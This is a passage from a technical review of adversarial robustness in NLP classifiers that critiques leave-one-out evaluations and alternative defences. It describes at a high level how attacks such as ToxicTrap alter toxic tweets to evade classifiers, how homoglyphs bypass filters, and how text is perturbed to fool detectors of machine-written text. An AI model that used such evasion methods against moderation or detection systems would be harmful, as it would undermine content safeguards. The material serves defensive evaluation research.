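Earlier work on translation is inconclusive about whether training on some kinds of errors protects against others. Belinkov and Bisk used scrambled words and keyboard typos to train a model that ignores the order of letters within a word, then tested it on unseen natural errors. This training lowered the BLEU score from 12.6 to 6.1 in French but raised it from 9.4 to 11.1 in German. Training on natural errors gave scores of about 27 in French and 26 in German.

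Those results are hard to interpret because the training seems to have been unstable. For a model that ignores letter order, adding scrambled words to the training data is the same as adding clean text. Yet adding them to training on keyboard typos lowered the French score on keyboard typos from 29.8 to 11.1 and raised the German score from 8.8 to 22.4.

A more direct experiment would use segmentation in the inference task. A tester could retrain the leave-one-out model without full shuffle and give full shuffle's share of the text to the other attacks. If accuracy on joined words recovered, conflict with full shuffle would be the likely cause of the drop. To check for dilution, the tester could keep every attack in the mix but give each one as much text as it has in matched training.

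## Results when the attacker searches for weaknesses

A search-based attack, unlike a random one, has to run again on each hardened model (one that has been through adversarial training). If training has blocked the alteration that used to work, the search tries others, so the model may face texts unlike any in its training mix.

Matched training is less convincing as an upper bound when the attack searches for a model's weaknesses. Let $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ be the model's parameters before and after adversarial training. If the developer generates the attacked texts once, before training, the model trains on $A(\theta_0, x, y)$ but is tested on $A(\theta_1, x, y)$. These have the same distribution for a random attack, but can differ greatly for a search-based attack, even though the attack has the same name in training and testing.

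Yoo and Qi ran both kinds of test. In the first, they gave a BERT trained on their A2T attack 1,000 altered texts that had fooled an ordinary BERT. It classified over 70% of them correctly on two sets of reviews. Those texts were made to fool the ordinary model, so the figure measures resistance to reused attack texts. In the second, they reran the attack on the A2T-trained model, as a real attacker with access to it would. The results below mostly come from reruns and are given as attack success rates, so lower is better.

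### ToxicTrap

Bespalov and colleagues designed ToxicTrap to make toxic text pass as harmless. It alters the most influential words first and stops when the classifier gives the harmless label or no permitted changes remain. They ranked the words in two main ways. The "unk" search replaces each word with an unknown-word token and measures the change in the model's score, while the "delete" search removes the word instead.

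The main target was a BERT model that classifies tweets as harmless, offensive or hateful. ToxicTrap attacked about 1,970 of the 2,042 toxic tweets in the test set, the 96.6% that the undefended model classified correctly.

They then trained some models on ToxicTrap itself and others on five attacks adapted to the same goal: DeepWordBug, TextBugger, A2T, PWWS and TextFooler. Training on those five amounts to one round of a leave-one-out test on six attacks, with ToxicTrap held out. The table gives ToxicTrap's success rate against each model.

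| Training | "unk" search | "delete" search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.23% | 71.46% |
| Matched (ToxicTrap, same search) | 11.17% | 21.97% |
| The five other attacks | 6.08% | 8.28% |

Training on the other five attacks protected the model better than matched training did. Measured by the fall in the attack's success rate, training on the other five gave 108% of the matched gain with the "unk" search and 128% with "delete". On Eger and Benz's three tasks, the figure was roughly between 25% and 75%.

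On clean tweets, the protection lowered recall from 0.710 to 0.641 and F1, which combines precision and recall, from 0.730 to 0.685. Matched training with the "unk" search slightly raised both, recall to 0.723 and F1 to 0.738.

It is unclear which search produced the 11.17% in the table. The main results list it under "unk", but the appendix lists the same row under "delete", and the published version from 2023 has the same conflict. The share of altered words suggests that "unk" is right. It is 33% in the disputed row, and against the other hardened models the "unk" search also altered 33% of words, while the "delete" search altered 28% to 29%. If the appendix is right, the five-attack model still does better under "delete", by 2.9 points, but there is no matched comparison under "unk".

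Those shares of altered words are puzzling, because ToxicTrap is supposed to alter at most 10% of a text. Short tweets could explain part of the excess, since changing one word in a five-word tweet alters 20% of it. But if the attack changed only one word per tweet, an average of 33% would require tweets of about three words, so the limit probably wasn't applied. Changing more words also makes a tweet more likely to stop being toxic, in which case the harmless label is correct and the attack hasn't really succeeded. Bespalov and colleagues noticed this with replacement words suggested by BERT, which removed the toxicity from two of their sample tweets. ToxicTrap's recommended version doesn't use BERT's suggestions, but its synonyms could sometimes have the same effect.

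The evidence for the reversal also comes from only one dataset and one held-out attack. On Wikipedia comments, Bespalov and colleagues tried only matched training, which cut the attack success rate from 99.3% to 60.3% for a toxic-or-not classifier and from 98.8% to 71.7% for one that assigns several labels. Neither the preprint nor the published version gives scores for their leave-one-out runs on the five adapted attacks.

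### Why the unseen mix did better than matched training

Bespalov and colleagues suggest that an unseen attack may share underlying patterns with the attacks in the training mix. Their attack settings show that the overlap is very large in this case.

| Attack | Character edits | Synonyms | Ranks words by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicTrap (held out) | Insert, delete, swap, lookalikes | 20 nearest words in an embedding | Replacing or deleting each word |
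| TextBugger | Insert, delete, swap, lookalikes | 5 nearest words in the same embedding | Deleting each word |
| DeepWordBug | Insert, delete, swap, replace | None | Deleting each word |
| A2T | None | 20 nearest words in the same embedding, or BERT's suggestions | Gradients |
| TextFooler | None | 50 nearest words in the same embedding | Deleting each word |
| PWWS | None | WordNet dictionary | Saliency (a word's effect on the score) |

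The adapted TextBugger makes every kind of edit that ToxicTrap makes. It considers fewer synonyms than ToxicTrap, but A2T and TextFooler cover the rest. In the "delete" test, three of the five training attacks also use ToxicTrap's ranking method. Only the combination of these parts is therefore new to the model, so the result provides little evidence about how the model would handle an unfamiliar operation.

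Overlap explains the protection, but it can't fully explain why the mix beat matched training, which has the most overlap. The rerun may explain the rest. A greedy search stops at the first set of alterations that works, so training on ToxicTrap might block one route to an error for each tweet and leave others open. Five attacks with different rankings and synonym lists would find more of those routes. This is a guess, but someone could test it by attacking the matched model with ToxicTrap, training on the new successes and checking whether the gap closes.

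The mix probably also contained more attacked tweets, because γ applies to each attack separately, so five attacks can add five times as many texts as one. Extra varied text can help even when no attack produced it. Yoo and Qi found that adding text generated by back-translation or SSMBA, another method of making variants of training texts, could lower the success rates of both attacks they tried, although on a small dataset it sometimes made the model less robust. But attacking a larger share of the training texts did not reliably help in their tests. The larger number of examples is therefore a plausible but unproven reason for the reversal. It could be tested with a matched model trained on five times as many ToxicTrap examples.

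Random variation between training runs is another possible explanation. The two matched models trained on almost the same attack, yet their success rates differ by nearly 11 points, about twice the mix's advantage under "unk". Some of that difference comes from the searches, but we can't tell how much because Bespalov and colleagues report only one figure for each model.

The attack success rate could also favour the mix, because ToxicTrap attacks only texts that the model first classifies correctly. If a model already misses the hardest toxic tweets, ToxicTrap doesn't attack them, and the success rate against that model is lower. Suppose the matched model catches 96.6% of unaltered toxic tweets, as the undefended model does. Then 14.2% of all toxic tweets would get past it, including those it misses without any attack. The five-attack model would let through the same share if it caught only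 91.4% of unaltered toxic tweets.

A drop that large is possible, given the fall in average recall, but the training seems more likely to have pushed the model in the opposite direction. About 17% of the original training tweets were harmless. Because every attacked tweet was toxic, adding tweets from one attack at γ = 0.2 would reduce that share to about 14%, and adding tweets from five attacks would reduce it to about 8%. A model trained on such a mix may call more tweets toxic. ToxicTrap succeeds only when the model labels a toxic tweet harmless, so it would then fail more often even if the model had not learned to recognize any alteration.

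The clean scores fit this explanation but don't prove it. Recall, averaged over the three classes, was 8.2 points lower in the five-attack model than in the "unk" matched model. If the whole loss fell on harmless tweets, the share wrongly flagged would be about 25 percentage points higher. But the loss could equally come from the hateful class, which has only 145 test tweets. A model can confuse hateful tweets with offensive ones, which doesn't help the attacker. Recall for each class would show where the loss occurred. A better test would adjust both models until they wrongly flag the same share of harmless tweets, then rerun ToxicTrap.

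The shared edits are the best-supported of these explanations for why the protection carried over at all. The extra advantage over matched training is much less certain, and a shift towards toxic labels could explain some or all of it.

### Training on word substitutions and testing on other attacks

Yoo and Qi compared A2T, which takes its replacement words from a synonym embedding, with a variant, A2T-MLM, which takes them from BERT. They were surprised to find that training on either attack lowered the success rate of the other. Training on the same attack used in testing cut its success rate by up to 70%. The two attacks differ only in the source of their replacement words, so the comparison doesn't test whether the training works against other kinds of alteration.

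The source of the replacement words did affect accuracy on clean text. Training on A2T, which uses synonyms, tended to improve accuracy on ordinary text or on text from other domains, while training on A2T-MLM, which uses BERT's suggestions, tended to lower both. BERT's suggestions can change the meaning, so some of the added training texts probably had the wrong label. A defender who adds an attack like A2T-MLM to the mix may lose accuracy on clean text without gaining more protection than a synonym attack could provide.

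Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, tested word-substitution training against a wider range of attacks. They trained a detector of machine-generated text against an attack that updates alongside it:

1. A separate open model and a small scoring network estimate which tokens matter most to the detector.
2. The attack slightly changes those tokens' embeddings, in the direction that most alters the open model's output, and converts the result back into candidate words of the same grammatical category.
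3. It substitutes the candidates one at a time until the detector is wrong or no important tokens remain.
4. It restores each original word that it can without losing the error.

The detector trains on the resulting examples, which get harder as the scoring network improves during training. The attack needs only the detector's output, so it can be used against commercial detectors that keep their parameters secret.

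Across 16 attacks, including edits and paraphrases, the average success rate against this detector was 5.53%. That was the lowest among the defences compared, but the next best was only 0.67 points higher, so the updating attack may add little. One of the 16 attacks could also work well despite the low average. As with ToxicTrap, the attacker alters only one class of text, in this case machine-written text, so a detector that labels more text as machine-written would also appear more robust.

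*The Best Defense is Attack* (2023) describes a related test on a different kind of model, a detector that recognises altered text. It reports good results against four attacks, including DeepWordBug, after training on BAE, PWWS and TextFooler. DeepWordBug edits characters while the three training attacks change words, so it is a harder test than another synonym attack. But recognising that a text has been altered is easier than recovering its label.

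Training that never alters any words has done much less against search-based attacks. Wang and Lin tested PGD, which trains the model on perturbed embeddings. On film reviews, TextFooler reduced an undefended BERT to 6.6% accuracy and a PGD-trained one to 8.7%. Against TextBugger, accuracy was 28.1% without PGD and 34.3% with it. For the newer DeBERTa, PGD made almost no difference against TextFooler and slightly lowered accuracy against TextBugger.

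### Attacks written by people

Human attackers aren't limited to a program's list of permitted edits. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, point out that human attackers make much larger changes and learn from each other's successes. To test whether synthetic attacks prepare a model for human ones, the paper uses Adversarial NLI (ANLI), an inference dataset that crowdworkers built in three rounds. In each round, crowdworkers wrote second sentences that fooled the current model, and researchers then trained a stronger model on them. These attacks are broader than those in Zéroe because the writer can invent a sentence instead of disguising an existing one.

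Sinha and colleagues trained BERT on ordinary inference data and the first of three rounds of human-written attacks, then added synthetic examples based on that first round. They tested the model on all three rounds, the last two of which it had not seen. To generate the synthetic examples, they compared standard word-substitution attacks with two methods that imitate the human examples. Direct imitation trains a text generator to write a new second sentence from the first sentence and the intended label. Guided imitation adds a small classifier that steers each word towards that label. In practice, guided imitation recombines phrases. For example, it turned a sentence about the growing population of Nassau County and another about the Crystal Mountain resort into a claim that Crystal Mountain's population had grown.

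| Added to the training data | Round 1 | Round 2 (unseen) | Round 3 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Direct imitation | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Guided imitation | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

The headline improvements, from 32.5% to 43.4% and from 29.4% to 40.2%, come from two different methods, although each method helped on both unseen rounds. Guessing would score about 33%, so the model went from roughly chance to somewhat better. This is a real improvement on examples selected for being hard, but the model is still far from reliable.

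Adding word substitution gave lower accuracy than adding nothing on round 2 and slightly higher accuracy on round 3. All four scores are below chance. On round 1, whose real examples were in the training data, adding TextFooler lowered accuracy by 20 points.

Wrong labels alone don't seem to explain TextFooler's poor result. The researchers judged 51 of 100 TextFooler examples to be correctly labelled, compared with 78 for guided imitation and only 39 for direct imitation, which still helped. An attack's strength was also a poor guide to its value for training. Among correctly labelled examples, TextFooler's fooled the model trained on round 1 in 98% of cases, compared with 87% for direct imitation and 88% for guided imitation. A tester who fills the pool with the most successful attacks could therefore prepare a model poorly for human attackers.

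Most of the benefit depended on having human attacks to imitate. When the generator imitated ordinary inference data instead, direct imitation scored 28.1% and 29.4% on the unseen rounds, and guided imitation scored 33.7% and 33.5%.

The results on hate speech are weaker. Sinha and colleagues trained on two rounds of a similar dataset and tested on two later ones. Guided imitation raised AUROC on the later rounds from 0.78 to 0.80 and from 0.77 to 0.79, but each new score has a standard error of about 0.02, so the gains could be due to chance. Direct imitation raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84 on the round it copied from but slightly lowered it on both later rounds, so a defender who tested only on that round would have chosen the wrong method.

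Human-written examples are expensive to collect, and the method needs a fair number of them. The first ANLI round supplied 16,900. With 1,024 of these, direct imitation raised accuracy on the unseen rounds to 36.5% and 36.1%, but with 500, accuracy on round 2 fell below the baseline. Accuracy on round 1 stayed below the baseline until the generator had about 8,000 examples.

These tests also don't rerun the attack against the hardened models, which is what makes the ToxicTrap results demanding. Crowdworkers wrote the later ANLI rounds to fool other models, before the hardened ones existed, so they could not probe the hardened models for weaknesses. ToxicTrap did run a new search against the hardened model, but it used familiar edits, whereas the crowdworkers wrote unfamiliar sentences. Sinha and colleagues leave a new round of human attacks on their hardened models to future work.

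## How a leave-one-out result can mislead, and how to check it

A claim that a model resists unseen attacks is usually based on its average performance across the held-out attacks. Even an accurate average can poorly predict how well a real attacker will do, so readers need to know how the testers produced it.

### Whether the next attack resembles the pool

The average gain is a good forecast for a new attack only if that attack is like a random draw from the same source as the pool. There is little reason to expect this. Eger and Benz picked attacks that people can mostly read through, and did not sample them in proportion to how often spammers use them. New attacks also probably attract attention because existing defences handle them badly, which would make them harder to defend against than a typical attack in the pool.

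Even a random draw of attacks would leave a lot of uncertainty about the gain on a new one. In high-level inference, the ten gains ranged from −6.3 to 26.4 points and averaged 12.3. If the gains are normally distributed, a 95% prediction interval for an eleventh attack runs from about −12 to 36 points. The same calculation for high-level tagging, where nine gains averaged 3.8 points, gives an interval from −2 to 10. Both intervals are rough, because there are few attacks and the leave-one-out models share most of their training text.

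A cruder estimate doesn't assume a normal distribution. If the K attacks in the pool and the new attack are all random draws from the same source, each is equally likely to have the lowest gain. The chance that the new attack has a lower gain than every attack in the pool is then about one in K + 1, or 10% for a pool of nine.

A reader should ask for the gain on every held-out attack, because if the gains vary widely, the average won't predict any one of them well.

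### When the attacker chooses

An attacker who can try several attacks will use the one that works best, so the lowest score across attacks matters more than the average. The table compares the lowest score with the average, using Eger and Benz's individual scores.

| Task and level | Lowest undefended score | Lowest leave-one-out score | Rise in the lowest score | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
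| Tagging, low | 80.52% (visual) | 84.49% (full shuffle) | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Tagging, mid | 46.91% (intruders) | 57.58% (intruders) | 10.7 | 5.6 |
| Tagging, high | 18.15% (intruders) | 19.44% (intruders) | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Inference, low | 53.07% (visual) | 70.77% (visual) | 17.7 | 5.5 |
| Inference, mid | 35.26% (visual) | 48.80% (visual) | 13.5 | 11.1 |
| Inference, high | 34.37% (visual) | 40.22% (visual) | 5.9 | 12.3 |

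In high-level tagging, the average gain of 3.8 points overstates the protection against an attacker who picks intruders, because the lowest score rises by only 1.3 points and stays close to the score from guessing, about 16%.

Judging the defence by its lowest score doesn't always make it look worse. At the low and mid levels, the lowest score rose by more than the average gain, because leave-one-out training happened to help a lot against the most damaging attacks. But an attacker can also choose the level, and will presumably choose the highest one that readers can tolerate.

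The leave-one-out scores in the table also come from different models. The 19.44% comes from a tagger that never trained on intruders, and the next-lowest high-level score, 24.99%, comes from one that never trained on the visual attack, so no single deployed model has both weaknesses. A tagger trained on the whole pool would have seen intruders, and matched training reached 81% against them. The 19.44% is better treated as a warning of how the deployed model might perform against a future attack as unfamiliar to it as intruders were to the tagger that never trained on them.

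Finding a model's lowest score requires running every attack against it. Eger and Benz did this for their single-attack taggers. The one trained on keyboard typos scored at least 29.55% on every high-level attack, although eight of the nine were new to it. That is ten points above the leave-one-out minimum. A defender couldn't have known to pick keyboard typos, but the result shows that training on a mix of attacks doesn't guarantee a better worst case.

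An attacker may also choose a different attack for each text. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 20% of texts. If they fool it on the same texts, having both doesn't help the attacker, but if there is no overlap, the attacker succeeds on 40%. The average score for each attack is the same in both cases, so a tester needs to save the result for every text and count the texts on which no attack fools the model.

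### Leakage from the held-out attack

Leakage means information about the test reaches the model or the people training it. One form is a near-copy of the held-out attack in the training mix, such as natural typos when the tester holds out keyboard typos. The usual symptom is a leave-one-out score almost as good as the matched score. The tester can check for this by removing the most similar attack from the mix, retraining, and measuring how much of the gain remains.

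Test texts can leak into the training data, just as attacks can. Salman and colleagues give two accounts of where their altered training messages came from. In one, the messages came from a 10% sample of the test spam, or 500 of 5,000 messages. The 300 messages in their robustness tests come from the same 5,000, so if that account is right, about 30 of them would have an altered copy in the training data. This overlap could matter a good deal because many of the differences between filters are under five points. Testers can prevent it by splitting the texts into training and test sets before altering any of them and by removing near-duplicates. Spam may need extra care because spammers reuse templates.

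Inserted material also needs to differ between training and testing. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* describes using one set of unrelated sentences for training and another for testing, so a model can't pass the sentence-injection test by memorizing the sentences.

Leakage can also happen when a tester chooses settings by their scores on the held-out attack. Suppose a tester tries ten equally good settings, and random variation gives their scores a standard deviation of two points. The best of the ten will look about three points better than it is, which is nearly as large as the average gain in high-level tagging. Choosing settings by their scores on clean text and known attacks avoids this bias. In the text-scoring study, the researchers aimed to set the medium training strength using the loss on clean development data.

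This kind of leakage is hard to spot in a published table, because the winning setting just looks good. The best check is an attack that the tester chose in advance and ran only once, after settling everything else. Dropping an attack from the pool after seeing its results causes a similar bias, so the tester should also settle the list of attacks in advance.

### Shortcuts in the data

A test can exclude the held-out attack from training and still be too easy if the training and test texts come from the same sources. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measures this effect for classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts. They compared standard cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both the training and test sets, with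 a version that holds out one whole dataset at a time.

Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUROC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher. For individual datasets, the gap in accuracy ranged from 1 to 25 points. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so the malicious-prompt classifiers could easily have learned the style of each dataset instead of what makes a prompt malicious.

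*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* reports a near-perfect prompt-leakage detector with no false alarms, but there is reason to be cautious about this result. Although the held-out attacks were kept out of training, the harmless prompts for training, validation and test all came from one collection. A detector could get the same scores by learning what that collection looks like and flagging everything else. It is unknown whether this detector did so, but testing it on harmless prompts from a new source would show whether it did.

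The size of the test also limits the claim. Each test set had about 2,000 prompts, half of them harmless. Even with no false alarms in 1,000 harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or 3,000 per million harmless prompts.

Leave-one-out tests on altered text can mislead in a similar way whenever clean and attacked texts have different labels or sources. The simplest check is to hold out a dataset and an attack together.

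### Unequal training data

Eger and Benz don't state how much text each model trained on, so some of the gap between their matched and leave-one-out taggers may come from a difference in the amount of training text. Without those amounts, the share of the matched gain is hard to interpret.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* has a version of the same problem. Training for each specialised model applies one kind of attack to every passage in the batch. Training for the combined model picks one of three kinds at random for each passage, so each kind is applied to only about a third of the passages if the choice is even. This disadvantage makes the combined model's good results more impressive.

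A tester can check whether the leave-one-out model has too little training data by training it on half the mix and then on all of it. If the held-out score is higher with the full mix, the model may still be short of data, and the share of the matched gain will depend on how much data the tester used.

### Too few training runs

Two models trained on the same data can differ because of the random seed, which affects things like the order of the training texts. The tester has to train more models to account for this variation, because testing on more texts doesn't reduce it.

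Eger and Benz report one score for each model and attack, so readers can't tell small gains from luck. Suppose scores on attacked text vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points. Even with three defended and three undefended models, the standard error of the gain would be $2\sqrt{1/3 + 1/3}$, or about 1.6 points. A gain of 1.3 points, like the one against high-level intruders, would then be indistinguishable from zero.

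Averaging the gains over attacks removes only part of the random variation from training. Each held-out attack has its own defended model, so some of the variation in those models cancels out. But every gain is measured against the same undefended model, so if that model is weak by chance, all the gains are too high. Retraining the undefended model a few times is therefore the most efficient improvement, because each extra run makes every comparison more reliable.

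Testers who report many attacks and levels should also expect some false positives. With 27 combinations and a 5% significance threshold, about one would appear significant by chance even if the training had no effect. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* uses a correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

A result for one model may not hold for a different size of the same model. The text-scoring study tested three sizes of one family of reward models, none of which had adversarial training as far as the researchers knew. Simple edits succeeded 86% of the time against the one-billion-parameter version, 57% against the three-billion version and 84% against the eight-billion version. Anyone who deploys a different size should repeat the test.

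### Weak searches

A search-based attack can have a low success rate because the model is robust or because the search stopped too soon. An appendix to *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* shows how large the difference can be. The researchers used simple edits to attack two retrievers, one with no adversarial training and one with strong training on that kind of edit.

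| Search | Undefended | Trained on simple edits | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 beams, 8 variants each, up to 128 steps | 72.16% | 9.28% | 62.9 points |
| 16 beams, 16 variants each, up to 512 steps | 99.66% | 78.01% | 21.7 points |

The larger search can test 256 candidates per step instead of 64 and run for four times as many steps, so its maximum budget is 16 times as large. The trained retriever looks nearly safe under the small budget, but the attack usually succeeds under the large one.

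The training did make the attack take more work. With the large budget, the average number of steps rose from 63 to 263, counting failures as 512 steps. This increase is a more useful finding than either success rate.

A bigger budget isn't always a better test, though. In one example, the search needed 407 edits to make an irrelevant passage rank first, and by then the second half of the passage was gibberish. Many of these successes wouldn't count as attacks under a strict definition. A tester should limit how much of the text the attack can change, then increase the number of queries until the success rate stops rising.

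A leave-one-out result also depends on the attack's search method. Bespalov and colleagues found that ToxicTrap succeeded against an undefended tweet classifier 72% of the time with the "unk" search and 90% with a beam search, which used about nine times as many queries. They ran only the greedy searches against their hardened models, so the 6% success rate against the model trained on five other attacks might be higher with a beam search.

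Random attacks also have a budget, even though they don't query the model. A spammer can send several randomly altered versions of a message and needs only one to arrive. If a filter catches 98.7% of altered messages and its mistakes are independent, there is a 12% chance that at least one of ten versions gets through. The mistakes probably aren't independent, since versions of the same message have a lot in common, but a tester can measure the actual rate by altering each test message ten times.

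### Reading an attack success rate

An attack success rate needs several other numbers beside it, partly because it leaves out the model's ordinary mistakes. If $r$ is the share of unaltered toxic texts that a classifier catches and $a$ is the attack success rate, the share of all toxic texts that get past it is

$$(1 - r) + r\,a$$

Bespalov and colleagues' toxic-or-not classifier, trained on Wikipedia comments, caught only 59.8% of toxic comments before any attack. Matched training cut ToxicTrap's success rate to 60.3%, but that rate counts only comments the classifier caught before they were altered. If matched training left the classifier's score on unaltered toxic comments unchanged, it catches only 24% of toxic comments under attack, rather than the roughly 40% that the success rate alone might suggest.

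The results should include the attack's success rate against the undefended model, because the attack may have been weak from the start. When Bespalov and colleagues limited ToxicTrap to the five nearest synonyms of each word and removed the character edits, its success rate against the undefended tweet classifier fell from 72% to 34%. A tester who reported 34% against a defended model, without the undefended figure, could make a useless defence look effective.

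A classifier can achieve a low attack success rate by labelling everything toxic. Its scores on clean text, especially the share of harmless texts it wrongly flags, would reveal this.

The success rate is more precise when more texts are attacked. The four percentages in the retriever test all match counts out of 291 passages, so 9.28% would be 27 successes. The true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 13%, and the range could be a little wider because the researchers attacked three passages for each query.

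If two models make different ordinary mistakes, their attack success rates are measured on different texts. For reward models, the text-scoring study avoids this by removing every prompt that any of the models already got wrong, then testing all the models on the same 100 prompts sampled from the rest. The comparison is fair, but it applies only to prompts that every model got right before the attack.

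### The case for using the method anyway

Most of these problems affect matched testing at least as much. A matched test can also have leaked texts, a single training run and a weak search, and the defender has already trained on the attack used in the test. Leave-one-out testing keeps that attack out of training, which makes it closer to conditions after deployment.

It also takes little compute when the attacks are random, because testing each model requires only an ordinary pass over the altered texts. Running the HotFlip search against a single three-billion-parameter reward model took about 24 hours on one high-end GPU, according to *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. Random attacks are easy to reproduce too, because a tester can publish the altered texts and anyone can run another model on them.

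Informative failures may be the strongest reason to use the method. A bad score is harder to explain away than a good one because the model trained on every other attack in the pool, while a good score can have many explanations, including a similar attack in the training mix. For example, a matched test would have shown only a gain and missed the loss on heavy segmentation.

### A reporting checklist

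The left column below lists what a tester should report. The right column gives each item for high-level tagging, using the scores from Eger and Benz.

| Item to report | Example |
|---|---|
| What each test held out | One character-level attack from a pool of nine |
| Most similar attacks left in the mix | Full shuffle for inner shuffle; natural typos for keyboard typos |
| Training mix | Equal parts from eight attacks and three levels; total size and clean share not stated |
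| How the testers chose the settings | Not stated in the paper; settings are in the public code |
| Accuracy on clean text | 96.65% undefended; 95.30% to 95.72% leave-one-out |
| Average accuracy under attack | 49.9% undefended; 53.7% leave-one-out; 73.8% matched |
| Range of leave-one-out gains | −1.2 points (phonetic) to 6.7 points (natural typos) |
| Lowest accuracy under attack | 18.15% undefended; 19.44% leave-one-out (both intruders) |
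| Test texts and training runs | About 2,000 sentences; one score per model and attack |
| Attacker's budget | Random alterations at p = 0.8, with no queries to the model |

For a search-based attack, the tester should also report the attack's success rate before and after training, the model's accuracy on unaltered texts, the number of texts attacked, and the limits on queries and edits.

A fair summary of the example is that leave-one-out training raised tagging accuracy by an average of 3.8 points across nine unseen, heavy character-level attacks, but lowered it by about one point on clean text and left it at 19% against the worst attack.

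## Other defences when the attack is unknown

Training on a mix of attacks prepares a model only for the features that an unseen attack shares with the mix. The defences below instead change the text before it reaches the model, the units the model takes as input, the training objective, or the number of models that vote. A defender can use most of them with or without such training.

### Correcting the text first

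The simplest correction is a lookup table that replaces each lookalike character (homoglyph) with the letter it resembles and deletes invisible characters. If the table covers every altered character, the classifier receives the clean text and the attack has no effect. Salman and colleagues did not test such a table, but a complete one should restore nearly all the performance their undefended BERT filter lost to homoglyphs, without retraining.

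An unknown attack can still get past the table by using a character that nobody has listed. Standard Unicode normalisation doesn't solve this, because it treats Cyrillic "а" and Latin "a" as different letters. The table can also damage legitimate text, such as by turning the Russian word "сор" ("litter") into "cop". Converting only words that mix two scripts prevents that, but an attacker can then avoid conversion by spelling a whole word in lookalikes.

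Correcting a typo means guessing the intended word rather than looking it up in a table. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, write that spelling checkers can often undo character-level attacks, and they cite Zéroe as an example. They rely on a 2019 study of spelling checkers, published a year before Zéroe, so it can't show how a checker would handle Zéroe's ten attacks. They also note that checkers fail against word-level attacks, as expected, since every substitute is a correctly spelled word.

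A large language model can attempt broader corrections. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* compares several defences for a BERT model that detects rumours in tweets. The researchers tested the defences against DeepWordBug and three other attacks. TFAdjusted replaces words with synonyms, TREPAT uses a language model to rephrase parts of the text, and ExplainDrive finds the most influential words and alters them in several ways. The table gives attack success rates.

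| Defence | DeepWordBug | TFAdjusted | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| Embedding-space training | 56.3% | 57.1% | 43.6% | 72.1% |
| Correction by a language model | 19.4% | 21.0% | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Averaging over rewrites | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |

Correction did far better than adversarial training against all four attacks. The main text doesn't list the attacks used for adversarial training here, but if they included the test attacks, that would only have helped adversarial training.

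Correction adds a language-model call for every text. The model might also tone down an insult while correcting it, or refuse to process the text. The researchers used the open model LLaMA for their own rewriting because many advanced models refuse potentially harmful content.

### Reading characters, bytes or images

A model can avoid broken subwords by using smaller units, such as characters, as input. In the comparison by Tao and colleagues, the character-level model handled corrupted characters better than the subword models did, but it was no better at handling missing words.

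Smaller units don't help with every character attack. A Cyrillic "а" is a different character from a Latin "a" and takes two bytes in UTF-8 instead of one, so character and byte models still receive unfamiliar input. A model that reads text as an image should do better, because the two letters look alike and invisible characters don't appear in the image. It would still have to handle shuffled letters and synonyms. This is an inference from how such models read text, and the result from Tao and colleagues is evidence only for characters.

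A character model processes longer sequences than a subword model, four times as long if a subword averages four characters. Self-attention, the part of BERT-like models that compares every unit with every other, then makes sixteen times as many comparisons unless the design shortens the sequence first. The defender also has to replace the existing model, which a correction table doesn't require.

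### Training without attacked text

Embedding-space training, which perturbs the token embeddings instead of the text, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, e(x)+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

where $e(x)$ is the embeddings of text $x$ and $\delta$ is a perturbation no larger than $\epsilon$. PGD approximates the worst $\delta$ by taking several small steps that increase the loss. FreeLB and TAVAT are variants that need less computation.

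Training uses no text attacks, so every attack in the test is new. But a perturbed embedding rarely matches the embedding of any real token. A typo that splits one token into three also changes the number of embeddings, which adding $\delta$ cannot do.

Confidence-based regularisation discourages the model from being too sure of its answers. Label smoothing does this by training towards a probability slightly below 100% for the correct label. TTSO divides the model's raw scores by a temperature of 10 during training, before converting them into probabilities. Wang and Lin propose a variant, TTSO++, that sets the temperature separately for each text:

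$$T = 10 + 0.5\,H(p)$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when the model is least certain. (One passage in their paper describes the rule the other way round, with lower temperatures for uncertain predictions.)

The table gives their results for RoBERTa on film reviews. The middle columns show accuracy on clean text and under two search-based attacks, and the last column shows training time relative to ordinary training.

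| Training | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 7.8% | 31.5% | 1 |
| PGD | 94.3% | 8.8% | 34.2% | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 95.1% | 6.4% | 36.9% | 2.6 |
| TAVAT | 95.2% | 9.2% | 37.4% | 4.2 |
| Label smoothing | 94.3% | 11.6% | 44.8% | 1.1 |
| TTSO | 94.7% | 45.6% | 56.8% | 1.1 |
| TTSO++ | 94.8% | 48.9% | 59.9% | 1.1 |

These results make embedding-space training hard to recommend. It took up to six times as long and gained at most 1.4 points against TextFooler, though somewhat more against TextBugger. It barely helped the rumour detector, but it slightly protected retrievers against inserted sentences in the text-scoring study.

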